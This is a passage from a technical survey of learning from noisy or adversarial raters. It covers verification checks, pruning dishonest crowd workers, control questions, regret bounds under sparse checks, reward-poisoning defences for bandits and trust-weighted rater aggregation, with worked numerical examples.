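The threshold comes from counting the possible sets of answers. Reviewers who judge the same r items can answer in 2^r ways, and a good reviewer gets every item right with probability (1 − p)^r. The fully correct set therefore makes up at least α(1 − p)^r of the total, whatever the bad reviewers do. If that exceeds 1/2^r, any set with a share of 1/2^r or less must be wrong. At least one such set always exists, because the 2^r shares add up to 1 and so average 1/2^r.

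At the threshold, bad reviewers can add to the other sets until all 2^r are equally common. The reviews would then look the same whatever the truth was, so they would provide no information about the unchecked items.

The case r = 2 shows how a few checks can settle many items. Suppose 30% of reviewers are good and make no mistakes. Any two items have four possible pairs of answers, and at least 30% of reviewers give the true pair. The four pairs' shares add up to 100%, so at least one pair has a share of 25% or less, and the learner can rule it out. If it rules out "yes, no", then a yes on the first item implies a yes on the second, and a no on the second implies a no on the first.

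For any two items, therefore, at least one value of the first would determine the second. Since each item has only two possible values, one of them must determine at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call this the item's *optimistic* value. Their algorithm first assumes that every item has the opposite, *pessimistic* value, and checks a random sample. If the sample contains no exceptions, the assumption is right for nearly all the items. If it contains an exception, that one verified label determines at least half of the remaining items, and the algorithm repeats on the rest.

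For larger r, the algorithm applies the same idea to groups of items, and the number of checks grows to about 2^(2r)/ε, where ε is the permitted share of errors. At r = 10 and ε = 0.05 that is about 21 million, even without the logarithmic factors. A slower method needs far fewer checks. Meister and Valiant show that, to within half the permitted error, a finite list of keys covers everything consistent with the reviews. With these numbers, their bound on the length of the list is about 7 × 10²⁴, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 57. Choosing the key that agrees with the most verified labels takes on the order of

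$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(r\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

checks, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. At δ = 0.05 this is about 660, times an unspecified constant. The developer pays for the saving in computing time, which grows at least as fast as n^r.

Neither method can guarantee a perfect key. If the reviews rule out only the possibility that all r items in a group are "no", then up to r − 1 items in the whole collection may be "no", and the number of checks needed to find them would grow with the size of the collection.

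The results also require on the order of n^r reviewers, so that enough good ones judge every possible group of r items. With 1,000 items, r = 2 requires about a million reviewers, and more than one quarter of them must be honest. For r = 10, the honest share only has to exceed 1 in 1,024, but the number of reviewers rises to about 10³⁰. That threshold is therefore a limit on what could be learned from the data in principle, and no real panel will come near it.

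Meister and Valiant give an example from market research. A company has product ratings from many kinds of customer and wants to know what students like, but it did not record which customers were students. It could hire a few students to rate some random products and use their ratings as the verified labels. A second company could use the same dataset but hire pensioners, and it would recover pensioners' preferences instead. The method finds the minority that agrees with the verified labels, so whoever supplies those labels determines which preferences are treated as correct.

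### Removing raters who fail a check

The methods so far check random items. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023), the learner uses the raters' votes to decide which items to check. The paper builds on an algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues, in which a share α of the raters never makes a mistake. Zeng and Shen allow each of these honest raters to be wrong with probability up to η on any question, and the other raters may answer however they like.

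Consider a pool of 100 raters, of whom 20 are honest and make no mistakes. If more than 80 of them give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, at least one of those who agree must be honest, so the answer is right and the developer can accept it without a check. More generally, dishonest raters can contribute at most a share 1 − α of votes for a wrong answer, and honest raters contribute at most ηα on average. A wrong answer can therefore expect at most

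$$1-\alpha+\eta\alpha = 1-(1-\eta)\alpha$$

of the votes, and the developer can trust an answer with more support than this.

If 80 or fewer of the 100 agree, the developer checks the question and removes everyone who got it wrong. If the majority was wrong, at least half the pool goes. If the majority was right, the minority goes, which is at least 20 raters. Either way, all 20 honest raters stay. In the slowest case, each check removes exactly 20 dishonest raters:

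| Checks used | Raters left | Honest share | Agreement that needs no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.20 | above 80% |
| 1 | 80 | 0.25 | above 75% |
| 2 | 60 | 0.33 | above 67% |
| 3 | 40 | 0.50 | above 50% |
| 4 | 20 | 1.00 | any |

After three checks, the developer would need a fourth only if there were an exact tie. In general, each check raises the honest share from α to at least α/(1 − α), and the developer needs at most 1/α − 1 checks to remove every dishonest rater.

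Zeng and Shen call this a win-win argument. Dishonest raters do no harm when they vote for the truth, and a check exposes them when enough of them vote against it to put the answer in doubt. The number of checks does not grow with the dataset because the pool runs out of dishonest raters. The raters may disagree on 100,000 questions out of a million, but after at most four checks, only honest raters remain to answer them.

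A single check can sometimes remove most of the unreliable respondents. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). A check on that question would remove all of them and could raise the share of honest respondents from 0.2 to 0.5 or more.

Pruning also avoids the long search for rare errors. At α = 0.01, pruning takes at most 99 checks. Choosing among a hundred candidates with random checks takes 35 checks if the wrong candidates err on 20% of items, but 757 if they err on only 1%, because most random checks land on items that a nearly correct candidate gets right. Pruning uses the votes to find the disputed items and checks only those.

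In a large crowd, the developer can't ask everyone every question, so they have to estimate agreement from a sample of raters. To allow for sampling error, Zeng and Shen's algorithm accepts an answer without a check only if agreement in the sample reaches 1 − (1 − η)α/4, and it relies on each check to remove only a share (1 − η)α/8 of the pool. With these fractions and perfect honest raters, it can take 29 checks to raise the honest share from 0.2 to 0.7, where the algorithm starts to follow the majority. Awasthi and colleagues say that their version needs at most 2/α checks, or ten in this case, but it uses the same fractions and appears to guarantee only a limit of about thirty. They also say that one check is enough at α = 0.4, which fits the idealized calculation, since 0.4/(1 − 0.4) is already about two-thirds.

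Polling enough raters to be sure of every label would take more votes per item as the dataset grew. Both algorithms avoid this by training a classifier on a small, carefully labelled set. They train a second one on a mixture of items that the first gets right and wrong, and a third on items where the first two disagree. The final classifier takes a majority vote of the three. It can reach an error of 1% even if each of the three has an error of 5% on its own training distribution, so only a small part of the data needs careful labelling. For a given α, the average number of votes per item then stays constant as the dataset grows.

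### When honest raters make mistakes

Perfect raters are hard to find. Once honest raters can slip, each check may remove some of them along with the dishonest ones, and pruning works only if the honest share still rises. With the algorithm's fractions, that requires η to be less than (1 − η)α/8. Zeng and Shen's theorem therefore assumes

$$\eta < \frac{\alpha}{16}$$

At α = 0.2, honest raters must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time. Error rates below this limit add few checks. Under the algorithm's update rule, a 1% error rate raises the number of checks from 29 to about 40.

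If honest raters make up no more than half the pool, the theorem requires their error rate to be below about 3% on every question, not just on average. The language-model judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong 7 to 9% of the time, so a minority of such judges would not qualify as honest raters. The theorem would not guarantee that pruning works with them, but pruning might still work in practice, since the condition protects against the worst behaviour the other raters could choose.

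Zeng and Shen give the number of checks as proportional to

$$T = \log_{1/(1-\eta)}\frac{\alpha-\alpha\eta}{\alpha-\eta}$$

As η goes to zero, T approaches 1/α − 1, not 1/α as the paper states. At α = 0.2, this gives the four checks in the idealized example. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which gives the number of checks only up to a constant factor.

### Control questions for crowd workers

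Companies that pay online workers to label data have long used a simpler version of these methods. They mix in *control questions*, whose answers they already know, and score each worker on them. Each control question takes up time the worker could have spent on a question the company needs answered. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many to include.

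They consider workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker has a constant bias, which may be different for each person, plus random noise. A worker answers ℓ questions, of which c are controls. The company estimates the worker's bias from the controls and subtracts it from the other answers. When it averages the corrected answers from many workers, the expected squared error is proportional to

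$$\frac{1}{\ell-c}\left(1+\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Adding controls increases the first factor because they displace real questions, and reduces the second because the company can measure each worker's bias more precisely. The best number of controls, c, is roughly √ℓ, where ℓ is the number of questions each worker answers. For a worker who answers 100 questions, the exact optimum is nine, and using either one control or fifty would raise the error by about two-thirds. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the company has more to estimate, and the best number rises to about 15.

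The company can use far fewer controls if it also compares workers with one another on the real questions. Those comparisons show how much higher one worker's answers are than another's, but not whether everyone's answers are too high, so the controls are needed only to determine the overall level. With n real questions, the best number of controls per worker is about ℓ/√n. For ℓ = 100, that is about five if there are 400 real questions and one if there are 10,000.

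This saving depends on having the right statistical model. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues gave the workers biases but analyzed their answers with a model that assumed they had none. The joint method then did best with almost half of all questions as controls, but was still less accurate than scoring workers on the controls alone. Shared biases also occur in real data. When 155 students estimated the prices of household goods, every one of them tended to guess too low. A second dataset, in which 386 people predicted the results of American football games, had no systematic bias, but nobody could have identified this difference from the estimates alone.

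The square-root rule applies to a different problem from the fixed counts earlier in this section. Zeng and Shen count how many verified labels a developer needs to reach a given error. Liu and colleagues fix the amount of work per worker and minimize the error, so the number of controls can grow with the amount of work. The labeling requirements also differ, because the company can give every worker the same nine control questions and may need only nine verified labels for the whole crowd.

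Having only a few control questions can also mislead a company that is trying to pick out its best workers. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers with ten control questions and found that selection improved with more controls. Ten questions give only a rough estimate of a worker's accuracy. If all 31 workers were right 60% of the time, there would be a 77% chance that at least one of them got nine or more of the ten right. The paper's selection method allows for this uncertainty. It chose fewer than ten workers and did better than a method that used every worker the budget allowed.

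### Whether reliability carries over

All these counts assume that reliability on the checked items carries over to the rest. This holds for the count of answer keys because the developer checks a random sample of the same items. Liu and colleagues assume it by modeling each worker's bias as constant across questions. They also warn that a worker's past record may be a poor guide, because earlier tasks can be very different from the current one.

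Zeng and Shen need a weaker version. A dishonest rater who answers the checked questions correctly stays in the pool, but can do harm later only by disputing another answer and risking another check. But the honest raters have to be reliable on every question. If each rater knows only one subject, nobody meets that condition, and a check in arithmetic may remove the one person who is right about medicine.

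Raters may also recognize the control questions and take care only with those, so that their accuracy on the controls no longer reflects their accuracy on other questions. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2018) describes the usual precaution of inserting the controls at random so workers don't know where they are. Using only a few controls saves the developer money, but the precaution then works less well. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), workers who repeatedly see questions from a small pool may identify and flag them.

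Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this problem by having the manager score items only after all the raters have finished, so no rater can know which items the manager will choose. This also suits open-ended work such as translation, where the manager can't write an answer key in advance because there may be many good answers. The approach is harder to use when new raters keep arriving, because the pruning algorithms require each new rater to first answer the questions that the developer has already checked, and anyone who has learned those few answers will pass.

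## How the check rate affects regret

The counts in the last section apply to a learner that can collect all its verified labels before it acts. A deployed chatbot has to keep answering while the checks come in. It loses reward on disputed questions until it has enough checks to identify the reliable raters, so its true regret depends on both how many checks it needs and how often they come.

### Waiting for enough checks

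Take the earlier medical example, where the ratings fit both a world in which answer A is better and a world in which B is better. Suppose that a check now shows only how an answer turned out for one patient. The better answer works 60% of the time and the other works 40% of the time, so the gap Δ is 0.2. Each check is then a vote for one of the worlds, and it points to the right one with probability 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random averages, the majority of n such votes is wrong with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/2). To bring this down to δ, the learner needs

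$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

checks, or about 150 for Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. (An exact calculation gives just under 70, but that number also grows as 1/Δ².)

Only checks on disputed questions help. If p = 0.05 and 10% of rounds are disputed, a useful check occurs once every 200 rounds on average, so 150 useful checks take about 30,000 rounds. About 3,000 of those rounds are disputed. A learner that cannot yet tell the worlds apart loses an average of 0.1 on each disputed round, or about 300 in total.

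If only 1% of rounds were disputed, the wait would be 300,000 rounds, but 3,000 of them would still be disputed and the regret would still be 300. Let μ be the disputed share. A smaller μ lengthens the wait and makes costly rounds rarer by the same factor, so it cancels:

$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{n}{p\mu}\times\mu\times\frac{\Delta}{2} = \frac{n\Delta}{2p} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p\Delta}$$

This assumes that the learner runs for long enough. In 10,000 rounds with 1% of questions disputed, it would encounter only 100 disputed questions and get about five useful checks. Its regret would be about 10, and it would never identify which world it was in.

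A 5% risk of settling on the wrong answer is also too high for a long run, because a learner that does so keeps losing 0.2 per disputed round. Designers usually set this risk, δ, to about 1/T. For a million rounds, that raises the number of useful checks to about 690 and the regret to about 1,380.

For a fixed gap, then, the regret from waiting is proportional to 1/p. A smaller gap takes more checks to detect, but each mistake adds less regret. If the gap can be any size, regret over T rounds is largest when the gap is just too small for the learner to detect by the end. The learner gets about pμT useful checks, which can reveal a gap of about 1/√(pμT), so the worst regret is on the order of √(μT/p). Some of the results below assume a fixed gap and give 1/p, while others allow the worst gap and give √(T/p).

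### Learning from checks alone

*Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a learner whose only feedback is the outcomes it requests. The learner chooses among K actions in each of T rounds and may request the outcome at most m times. Each requested outcome shows how well every action would have done in that round, including those the learner did not choose.

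The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, by two of the same researchers, describes the algorithm. The learner gives each action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round it checks the outcome with probability p = m/T. If it checks, it multiplies the weight of each action by exp(−ηℓ/p), where ℓ is the action's loss and η sets the size of the adjustment. Dividing by p makes up for the unchecked rounds, so the learner's estimate of each action's total loss is right on average. At p = 0.05, for example, each observed loss counts twenty times.

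The expected regret is at most

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{m}}$$

With two actions, no method can guarantee less than 0.14T/√m. For 10,000 rounds, these formulas give:

| Checks | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,177 | 140 |
| 500 | 527 | 63 |
| 2,000 | 263 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 118 | 14 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many checks. The average loss per round depends on the number of checks, m, but not on the number of rounds, T. At a fixed check rate p, m equals pT and the total regret is on the order of √(T/p). The proof of the lower bound uses the worst gap for the given number of checks. In that case, with 500 checks, one outcome comes up 51.1% of the time, which is too close to 50% for 500 observations to detect the difference reliably.

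The learner has to choose the checked rounds at random. If an opponent controlled the outcomes and knew which rounds the learner would check, it could make a bad action do well in those rounds only. Crowd workers who recognise control questions create the same problem.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved that average regret can fall to zero as T grows if the number of checks grows slightly faster than the logarithm of T. Because this result only describes the limit, it is a poor guide for setting a budget. The textbook's version requires more than about log₂T × log₂log₂T checks, which is 86 for a million rounds. With 86 checks and two actions, the upper bound still allows an average regret of 0.13 per round, or 127,000 in total.

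Learning is much faster if one action never makes a mistake, because one observed loss is then enough to rule an action out, just as one contradiction eliminated an answer key in the last section. The regret bound falls to the order of ln(KT)/p, which is about 200 for two actions, 10,000 rounds and 500 checks.

A check reduces regret more if it comes before the learner acts. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), a query reveals the best action for the current round before the learner chooses. With k queries in T rounds, the regret is on the order of T²/k², ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 2,000 queries in 10,000 rounds, that is 25, compared with 224 for T/√k. A developer can get this kind of check by having an expert review an answer before the user sees it, though the user has to wait.

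### How little corruption it takes

Most chatbots do have feedback that is easy to collect, but a learner that uses it can do very badly after only a few false scores. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes an attacker who sees each action and its reward and can change the reward before it reaches the learner. The attacker picks a bad action as the target and sets the reward of every other action to zero.

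In the earlier example, an honest answer is worth 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6. Suppose the attacker leaves the flattering answer's rewards alone and reports zero for every honest answer. A good bandit algorithm soon estimates the honest answer's reward as zero and tries that answer only occasionally. Ignoring constants, it tries it about ln T/0.6² times in T rounds, or 26 times in 10,000. The attacker has to change only those 26 rewards to make the learner lose 0.3 in nearly all the remaining rounds.

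About log T changes can force regret proportional to T on any algorithm whose normal regret grows as log T. Rangi and colleagues also proved that far fewer changes cannot force this much regret on the common UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm. UCB picks the action with the highest plausible value, so it periodically returns to actions it has rarely tried. Once t is large enough, it tries every action at least ln(t/2) times in t rounds, whatever rewards it sees.

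A biased verifier can do the same damage without an attacker. If it always rejects a certain type of correct answer, the model stops producing that type, and the training record will contain few examples of the error. A record with few wrong verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the verifier did little harm.

The simplest defence against the attack is for the learner to check every answer until it has identified the best action with an error probability of 1/T. It then keeps choosing that action and ignores all further feedback, so an attacker who changes every unverified reward gains nothing. The number of checks grows as ln T/Δ² for each inferior action, and the regret as ln T/Δ. With a gap of 0.3, each inferior action requires roughly 100 checks in 10,000 rounds and 150 in a million, again ignoring constant factors. Rangi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can keep regret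 on the order of log T with substantially fewer than log T checks.

Another of their theorems shows that if the learner has N checks and the attacker can change all the unchecked feedback, the regret is at least on the order of T√(K/N). Reaching the usual √T would therefore take a number of checks proportional to T. This is consistent with the logarithmic result, which holds for a fixed gap as T grows, because the T√(K/N) bound is for the gap that is hardest to detect with N checks.

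Rangi and colleagues' last algorithm handles attackers who can change rewards by a total of at most C and must do so before they see the learner's choice. With B checks over T rounds, its regret is on the order of the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. Suppose a shared bias of 0.3 affects 10% of rounds, so C is 0.03T. The guarantee is then better than that of a robust algorithm without checks only if B exceeds (T/C)², which is about 1,100 however long the learner runs.

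### One trust weight per rater

These defences use the checks to learn about the actions. If the same raters score every answer, the learner can use the checks to learn about the raters instead. Ghasemi and Crowley (February 2026) give each rater a single weight. When a check returns the value z, the algorithm multiplies each rater's weight by exp(−η|y − z|), where y is the score that rater gave, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weighted average of the scores becomes the reward, which any reinforcement learning method can use.

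Suppose the biased raters' average error against the checks exceeds the honest raters' by at least γ. Each check then multiplies the ratio of the biased group's weight to the honest group's by about exp(−ηγ). With eight biased raters and two honest ones, the ratio starts at 4:1. If η = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, it falls to 1:100 after 24 checks. The published formula counts time steps instead of checks, although the algorithm changes the weights only after a check. At p = 0.05, those 24 checks would take about 480 rounds.

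In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. 80% of the raters gave +10 for a worthless "candy" square and −1 for stepping into lava, for which the true reward was −50. The checks covered only the lava, but they identified the raters who understated the danger, and the agent then gave less weight to those raters' scores for the candy. In another test, 80% of the raters penalised a simulated one-legged robot for moving. The robot still learned to hop, while a robot trained on the plain average of the scores stood still.

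The grid test worked because the same raters were wrong about both the lava and the candy. If they had been right about the lava and wrong only about the candy, the checks would have increased the learner's trust in them.

A single weight per person also fails when nobody is reliable on every subject. Suppose a panel consists of a physician who is wrong about law and a lawyer who is wrong about medicine, and 60% of the checks fall on medical questions. The physician agrees with the checks more often, so her weight approaches 1. The learner then gets the legal questions wrong, and more checks make this more certain.

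### Trust that depends on the question

In their later paper, Ghasemi and Crowley let the weight depend on the situation. Their algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, describes each situation by a list of d numbers, x, and repeats these steps:

1. For each rater m, it predicts a trust weight between 0 and 1, σ(θₘ·x), where θₘ is that rater's own set of coefficients.
2. For each action, it estimates the reward as a linear function of x and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It chooses the action with the highest total.
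3. Every rater scores the chosen action.
4. With probability p, a check shows whether the action was good. The algorithm records which raters' scores agreed with the check and adjusts their coefficients by one small step.
5. It updates its estimate of the action's reward, counting each score in proportion to the rater's trust weight.

The physician can now have a high weight on medical questions and a low one on legal questions. One check still updates every rater's trust model, but each model has to learn a boundary between two regions instead of a single number, which takes more checks.

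Ghasemi and Crowley give a bound on the true regret, which holds with high probability. Up to constants and logarithms, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}} + d\sqrt{T} + \epsilon T$$

The first term is the regret from learning whom to trust. The VC dimension, d_VC, measures how complicated the boundary between trust and distrust can be, and equals d + 1 if the boundary is flat. The second term is the usual regret from learning the rewards. In the last term, ε is the largest bias that a rater may have and still count as reliable, so the checks never remove this regret. With d = 20, p = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the terms are about 2,050, 2,000 and 200 for 10,000 rounds. For a million rounds, each is about 20,000, and beyond that the last term dominates.

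If the algorithm trusts a biased rater, its reward estimates converge to the wrong values and the regret grows in proportion to T. If it distrusts an honest rater, it only loses data. When it keeps a share ρ of the honest scores, the second term becomes d√(T/ρ), so discarding three-quarters of those scores doubles the term. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore recommend a cautious threshold for trusting a rater.

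That advice is sound for long runs but less clearly sound for short ones. Suppose false trust adds 0.1 regret per round. Over a million rounds it adds 100,000, while doubling the second term adds 20,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the two amounts are 1,000 and 2,000. These figures omit constants, so the crossover could be somewhere else, but a developer with few rounds ahead may do better to keep a slightly biased rater.

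### What the regret bound establishes

The factor 1/√p does not match the lower bound in Ghasemi and Crowley's impossibility theorem, though they claim that it does and that the factor therefore cannot be improved in general. The lower bound fixes the gap and shows that the learner needs on the order of 1/(pμ) rounds to tell the two worlds apart. As calculated above, μ then cancels and the regret is on the order of 1/p, which does not grow with T. In the medical example, it is about 300 whether the learner runs for 30,000 rounds or 30 million. The first term of the upper bound, with d_VC = 21, would be about 112,000 for the longer run. The two bounds are compatible but far apart.

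Letting the gap shrink as T grows would give a lower bound of order √(T/p), as in label-efficient prediction. But honest and biased raters would then give almost the same scores, and a check could hardly distinguish them. The upper bound assumes that each comparison with a check identifies a rater's reliability better than chance by a fixed margin, and it hides a factor that grows as this margin shrinks. A proof that the bounds match would have to account for this factor.

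The first term can probably be improved. The proof assumes that after n checks, the trust model misjudges a rater with a probability on the order of √(d_VC/n). That rate is the right one when no boundary in the chosen class fits perfectly. The theorem already assumes that the true boundary is in the class and that the comparisons have a fixed margin. Standard results for classification then give a faster rate, on the order of d_VC/n. Adding up the errors over all rounds, the first term becomes about d_VC ln T/p instead of √(T d_VC/p). With d_VC = 21, p = 0.05, and the error probability capped at 1, the sums are:

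| Rounds | Misjudged rounds, slower rate | Misjudged rounds, faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,700 | 1,750 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,600 | 3,700 |

The faster rate would also bring the upper bound much closer to the lower one, since both bounds would then scale as 1/p. However, both rates assume a trust model that fits the past comparisons as well as possible, whereas the algorithm takes only one small step after each check.

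A more serious problem is that the proof counts only the reward lost in each misjudged round, which is at most 1. The false scores from that round also enter the reward estimate, and the algorithm never reweights them. Rangi and colleagues showed that about log T false rewards can be enough to keep a standard algorithm away from the best action permanently. CESA-LinUCB's proof allows far more misjudged rounds than that. To complete the proof, Ghasemi and Crowley would have to show that later, better-weighted scores outweigh the early false ones.

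Even if the bound holds, it may not justify using the raters at all. A learner could ignore them and rely on the checks. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) contains a simple way to do this. The learner divides the T rounds into blocks of k, pays for one observation at a random point in each block, and passes only these to an ordinary learning algorithm. If the algorithm's regret with feedback in every round is r(T), its regret with paid feedback is at most k·r(T/k), plus the price of the observations. With k = 1/p and r(T) = √(dT), the regret is

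$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{d\,pT} = \sqrt{\frac{dT}{p}}$$

This is slightly smaller than the first term of the bound for CESA-LinUCB, and there are no other terms to add.

The comparison is a little unfair because the formula assumes that each observation is informative about every action, whereas CESA-LinUCB's checks show only whether the chosen action was good. For K actions with separate reward functions, a known bound with feedback in every round is √(KdT). With K = 5, d = 20, p = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the same calculation gives about 4,470 for checks alone. The bound for CESA-LinUCB is about 4,050 plus the tolerated bias, but both figures omit constants, so the difference means very little.

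The biased raters should help more when their errors follow a simpler pattern than the rewards do. If the raters were wrong only when a single feature was high, d_VC would be about 2 and the first term would fall from 2,050 to about 630. A learner that used only the checks would still have to learn the rewards of all five actions from 500 observations.

### The simulation

Ghasemi and Crowley tested CESA-LinUCB on the panel of ten described earlier, with two honest raters, five who approve of everything and three who invert the truth in half of the situations. There were 20 features and five actions. The algorithm's true regret levelled off near 100, while the regret of the plain average and of the median kept growing. The honest raters ended up with most of the weight, and the weight of the three who sometimes invert the truth varied with the situation.

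Describing the panel as 80% adversarial makes the task sound harder than it is. The five constant scores cancel out. Where the other three adversarial raters invert the truth, the two honest raters outweigh them once each of them has less than two-thirds of an honest rater's weight, so the trust model only needs to be roughly right to reverse the ranking.

The five approving raters also break one of the theorem's assumptions, because they agree with the check whenever the chosen action is good. Once the learner picks good actions more than half the time, most checks count in their favour. This does little harm here because their scores cancel. But a rater who approved of everything except certain good answers could regain trust the same way.

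At check rates below about 1%, the trust models failed to converge. Regret fell steeply as the rate rose from there to about 5%, and further checks made little difference. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that checking 5% of interactions is enough.

There are at least two possible explanations for that threshold. The first two terms of the bound are equal when p = d_VC/d², which is 5.25% here, so above that rate the regret from learning the rewards would dominate. Or the threshold may depend on the number of checks rather than the check rate. If these runs lasted 5,000 rounds, as the tests with different numbers of features did, then 1% is only 50 checks for trust models with about 20 coefficients each, and 5% is 250. If so, 250 checks would also be enough for 500,000 rounds, a rate of 0.05%. Varying the length of the runs would show which explanation is right, and until someone does that, it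 isn't safe to assume that the 5% figure applies to other problems.

The most important comparison is with a learner that uses only the checks. Ghasemi and Crowley list this learner among their baselines and call it one of the two "discriminating" comparisons, but they don't give its regret in their discussion of the results or in the captions. The simulation therefore shows that CESA-LinUCB beats methods without checks, but not that it makes better use of the checks than a learner that ignores the raters.

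### Choosing a check rate

So far, more checks have always been better. Once each check has a price c, measured in the same units as the reward, the developer has to balance the two costs. Using √(dT/p) for the regret, the total is

$$\sqrt{\frac{dT}{p}} + c\,pT$$

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the cheapest rate:

$$p = \left(\frac{d}{4c^2T}\right)^{1/3}$$

Rewards here run from 0 to 1, so at c = 1 a check costs as much as the difference between the worst possible answer and the best. With d = 21 and c = 1:

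| Rounds | Best check rate | Number of checks | Regret | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1% | 810 | 1,610 | 2,420 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% | 17,400 | 34,800 | 52,100 |

The best number of checks grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds takes about 22 times as many checks. At the best rate, the regret is twice the cost of the checks. The best number also depends on c, the price of a check. At c = 10, a developer with 10,000 rounds should buy only about 170 checks.

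These numbers leave out constants and logarithms. If the true regret were ten times √(dT/p), the best rate would be 4.6 times as high, or about 3,700 checks in 10,000 rounds. The formula is therefore better for showing how the rate should change with T and c than for setting it. Small errors in the rate add little to the total. Checking half as often as the formula suggests raises the total by 11%, and checking twice as often raises it by 14%. With a fixed rate of 5%, the total would be only 5% higher than at the best rate over 10,000 rounds, but 35% higher over a million.

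Other work supports the exponent. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) studies a learner that must pay c for each reward it observes, and can observe the reward of any action, including those it didn't choose. The combined cost of mistakes and observations is at most on the order of (cKd)^(1/3) T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The paper cites earlier lower bounds with the same power of T, which also appears in Rangi and colleagues' bound on regret plus checks. If the checks are the only useful information, no check rate can make the combined cost grow more slowly than T^(2/3) in the worst case.

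Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is worse than the √T of an ordinary bandit problem. A learner that always sees its rewards can compare two similar actions with little regret, because choosing the slightly worse one loses almost no reward. If observing a reward carries a penalty c, the comparison adds at least c to the regret per observation, however similar the actions are.

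When one action is clearly better, the learner's regret can grow much more slowly than T^(2/3). Baudry and colleagues identify cKd·ln T/Δ² as the expected cost of information in that case. The learner benefits only over a long run. With c = 1, K = 5, d = 20 and Δ = 0.2, the expected cost is about 34,500 for a million rounds, compared with 46,400 under the worst-case formula. For 10,000 rounds it is about 23,000, which is more than the learner could lose by never checking.

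### Checking early

A constant check rate is easy to analyze, but it spreads the checks over the whole run, so some come too late to prevent most of the losses. In the medical example, a 5% rate over 30,000 rounds uses 1,500 checks, of which 150 fall on disputed questions, and the learner loses about 300 while collecting them. If it instead checks each of the first 1,500 rounds, it still gets 150 useful checks, but only 150 disputed rounds pass before it has learned the answer, and it loses about 15.

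Krueger and colleagues argue that when the rewards do not change over time, the best plan is to check for a while and then stop for good. If a check is not worth making now, it will not be worth making in the next round, because the learner will know nothing new and will have fewer rounds left in which to use the information.

Deciding when to stop checking is harder. A learner that values each check on its own will stop too early, since a single result rarely changes which action it prefers. Krueger and colleagues' rule estimates how many checks in a row it would take for the second-best action to look as good as the best. The learner keeps checking as long as the total penalty for those checks is below a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In simulations over 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative at a given penalty per check, but it was more reliable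 when the penalty changed.

The argument for stopping checks fails if the raters or the questions change. Suppose a learner has correctly decided to follow the panel on medical questions, and new guidance then makes the panel's answer wrong. A learner that has stopped checking loses 0.2 on every disputed question from then on. If it still checks 1% of rounds, it needs about 150,000 rounds to collect 150 useful checks, and loses about 3,000 before it corrects the mistake. At 5%, it needs 30,000 rounds and loses about 600.

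## Which answers to check

Suppose a judge model scores a chatbot's answers correctly except on one kind of question, which makes up 1% of the total. If the developer checks 100 random answers, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them comes from that 1%, in which case the checks would only confirm that the judge is right about the other questions. If the developer could narrow the search to one tenth of the answers, and that tenth contained all the errors, 100 random checks within it would find about ten errors, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 38,000.

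The pruning method checks only questions on which raters disagree. A developer with a single judge has no disagreement to use and needs another sign that an answer is worth checking. Several papers from 2026 propose such signs.

### Correcting for uneven checks

If the developer checks suspicious answers more often, the checked answers no longer represent the rest. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and a filter flags 1,000 of them. Of the flagged answers 30% are wrong, and of the others 2%, so 480 answers are wrong in total, or 4.8%. The developer checks each flagged answer with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/90. On average, the results are:

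| | Checks | Errors found | Weight per error | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 2 | 90 | 180 |

Of the 600 checked answers, 152 are wrong, which would suggest an error rate of 25%. Counting each error as 1 divided by the probability of checking that answer gives the correct total of 480 errors.

Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, use the same correction during learning. Let h be the value that the learner predicts for an answer from the proxy feedback, Y the verified value, and ρ the probability of a check. Q is 1 if the learner makes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The learner then records

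$$\Phi = h + \frac{Q}{\rho}(Y-h)$$

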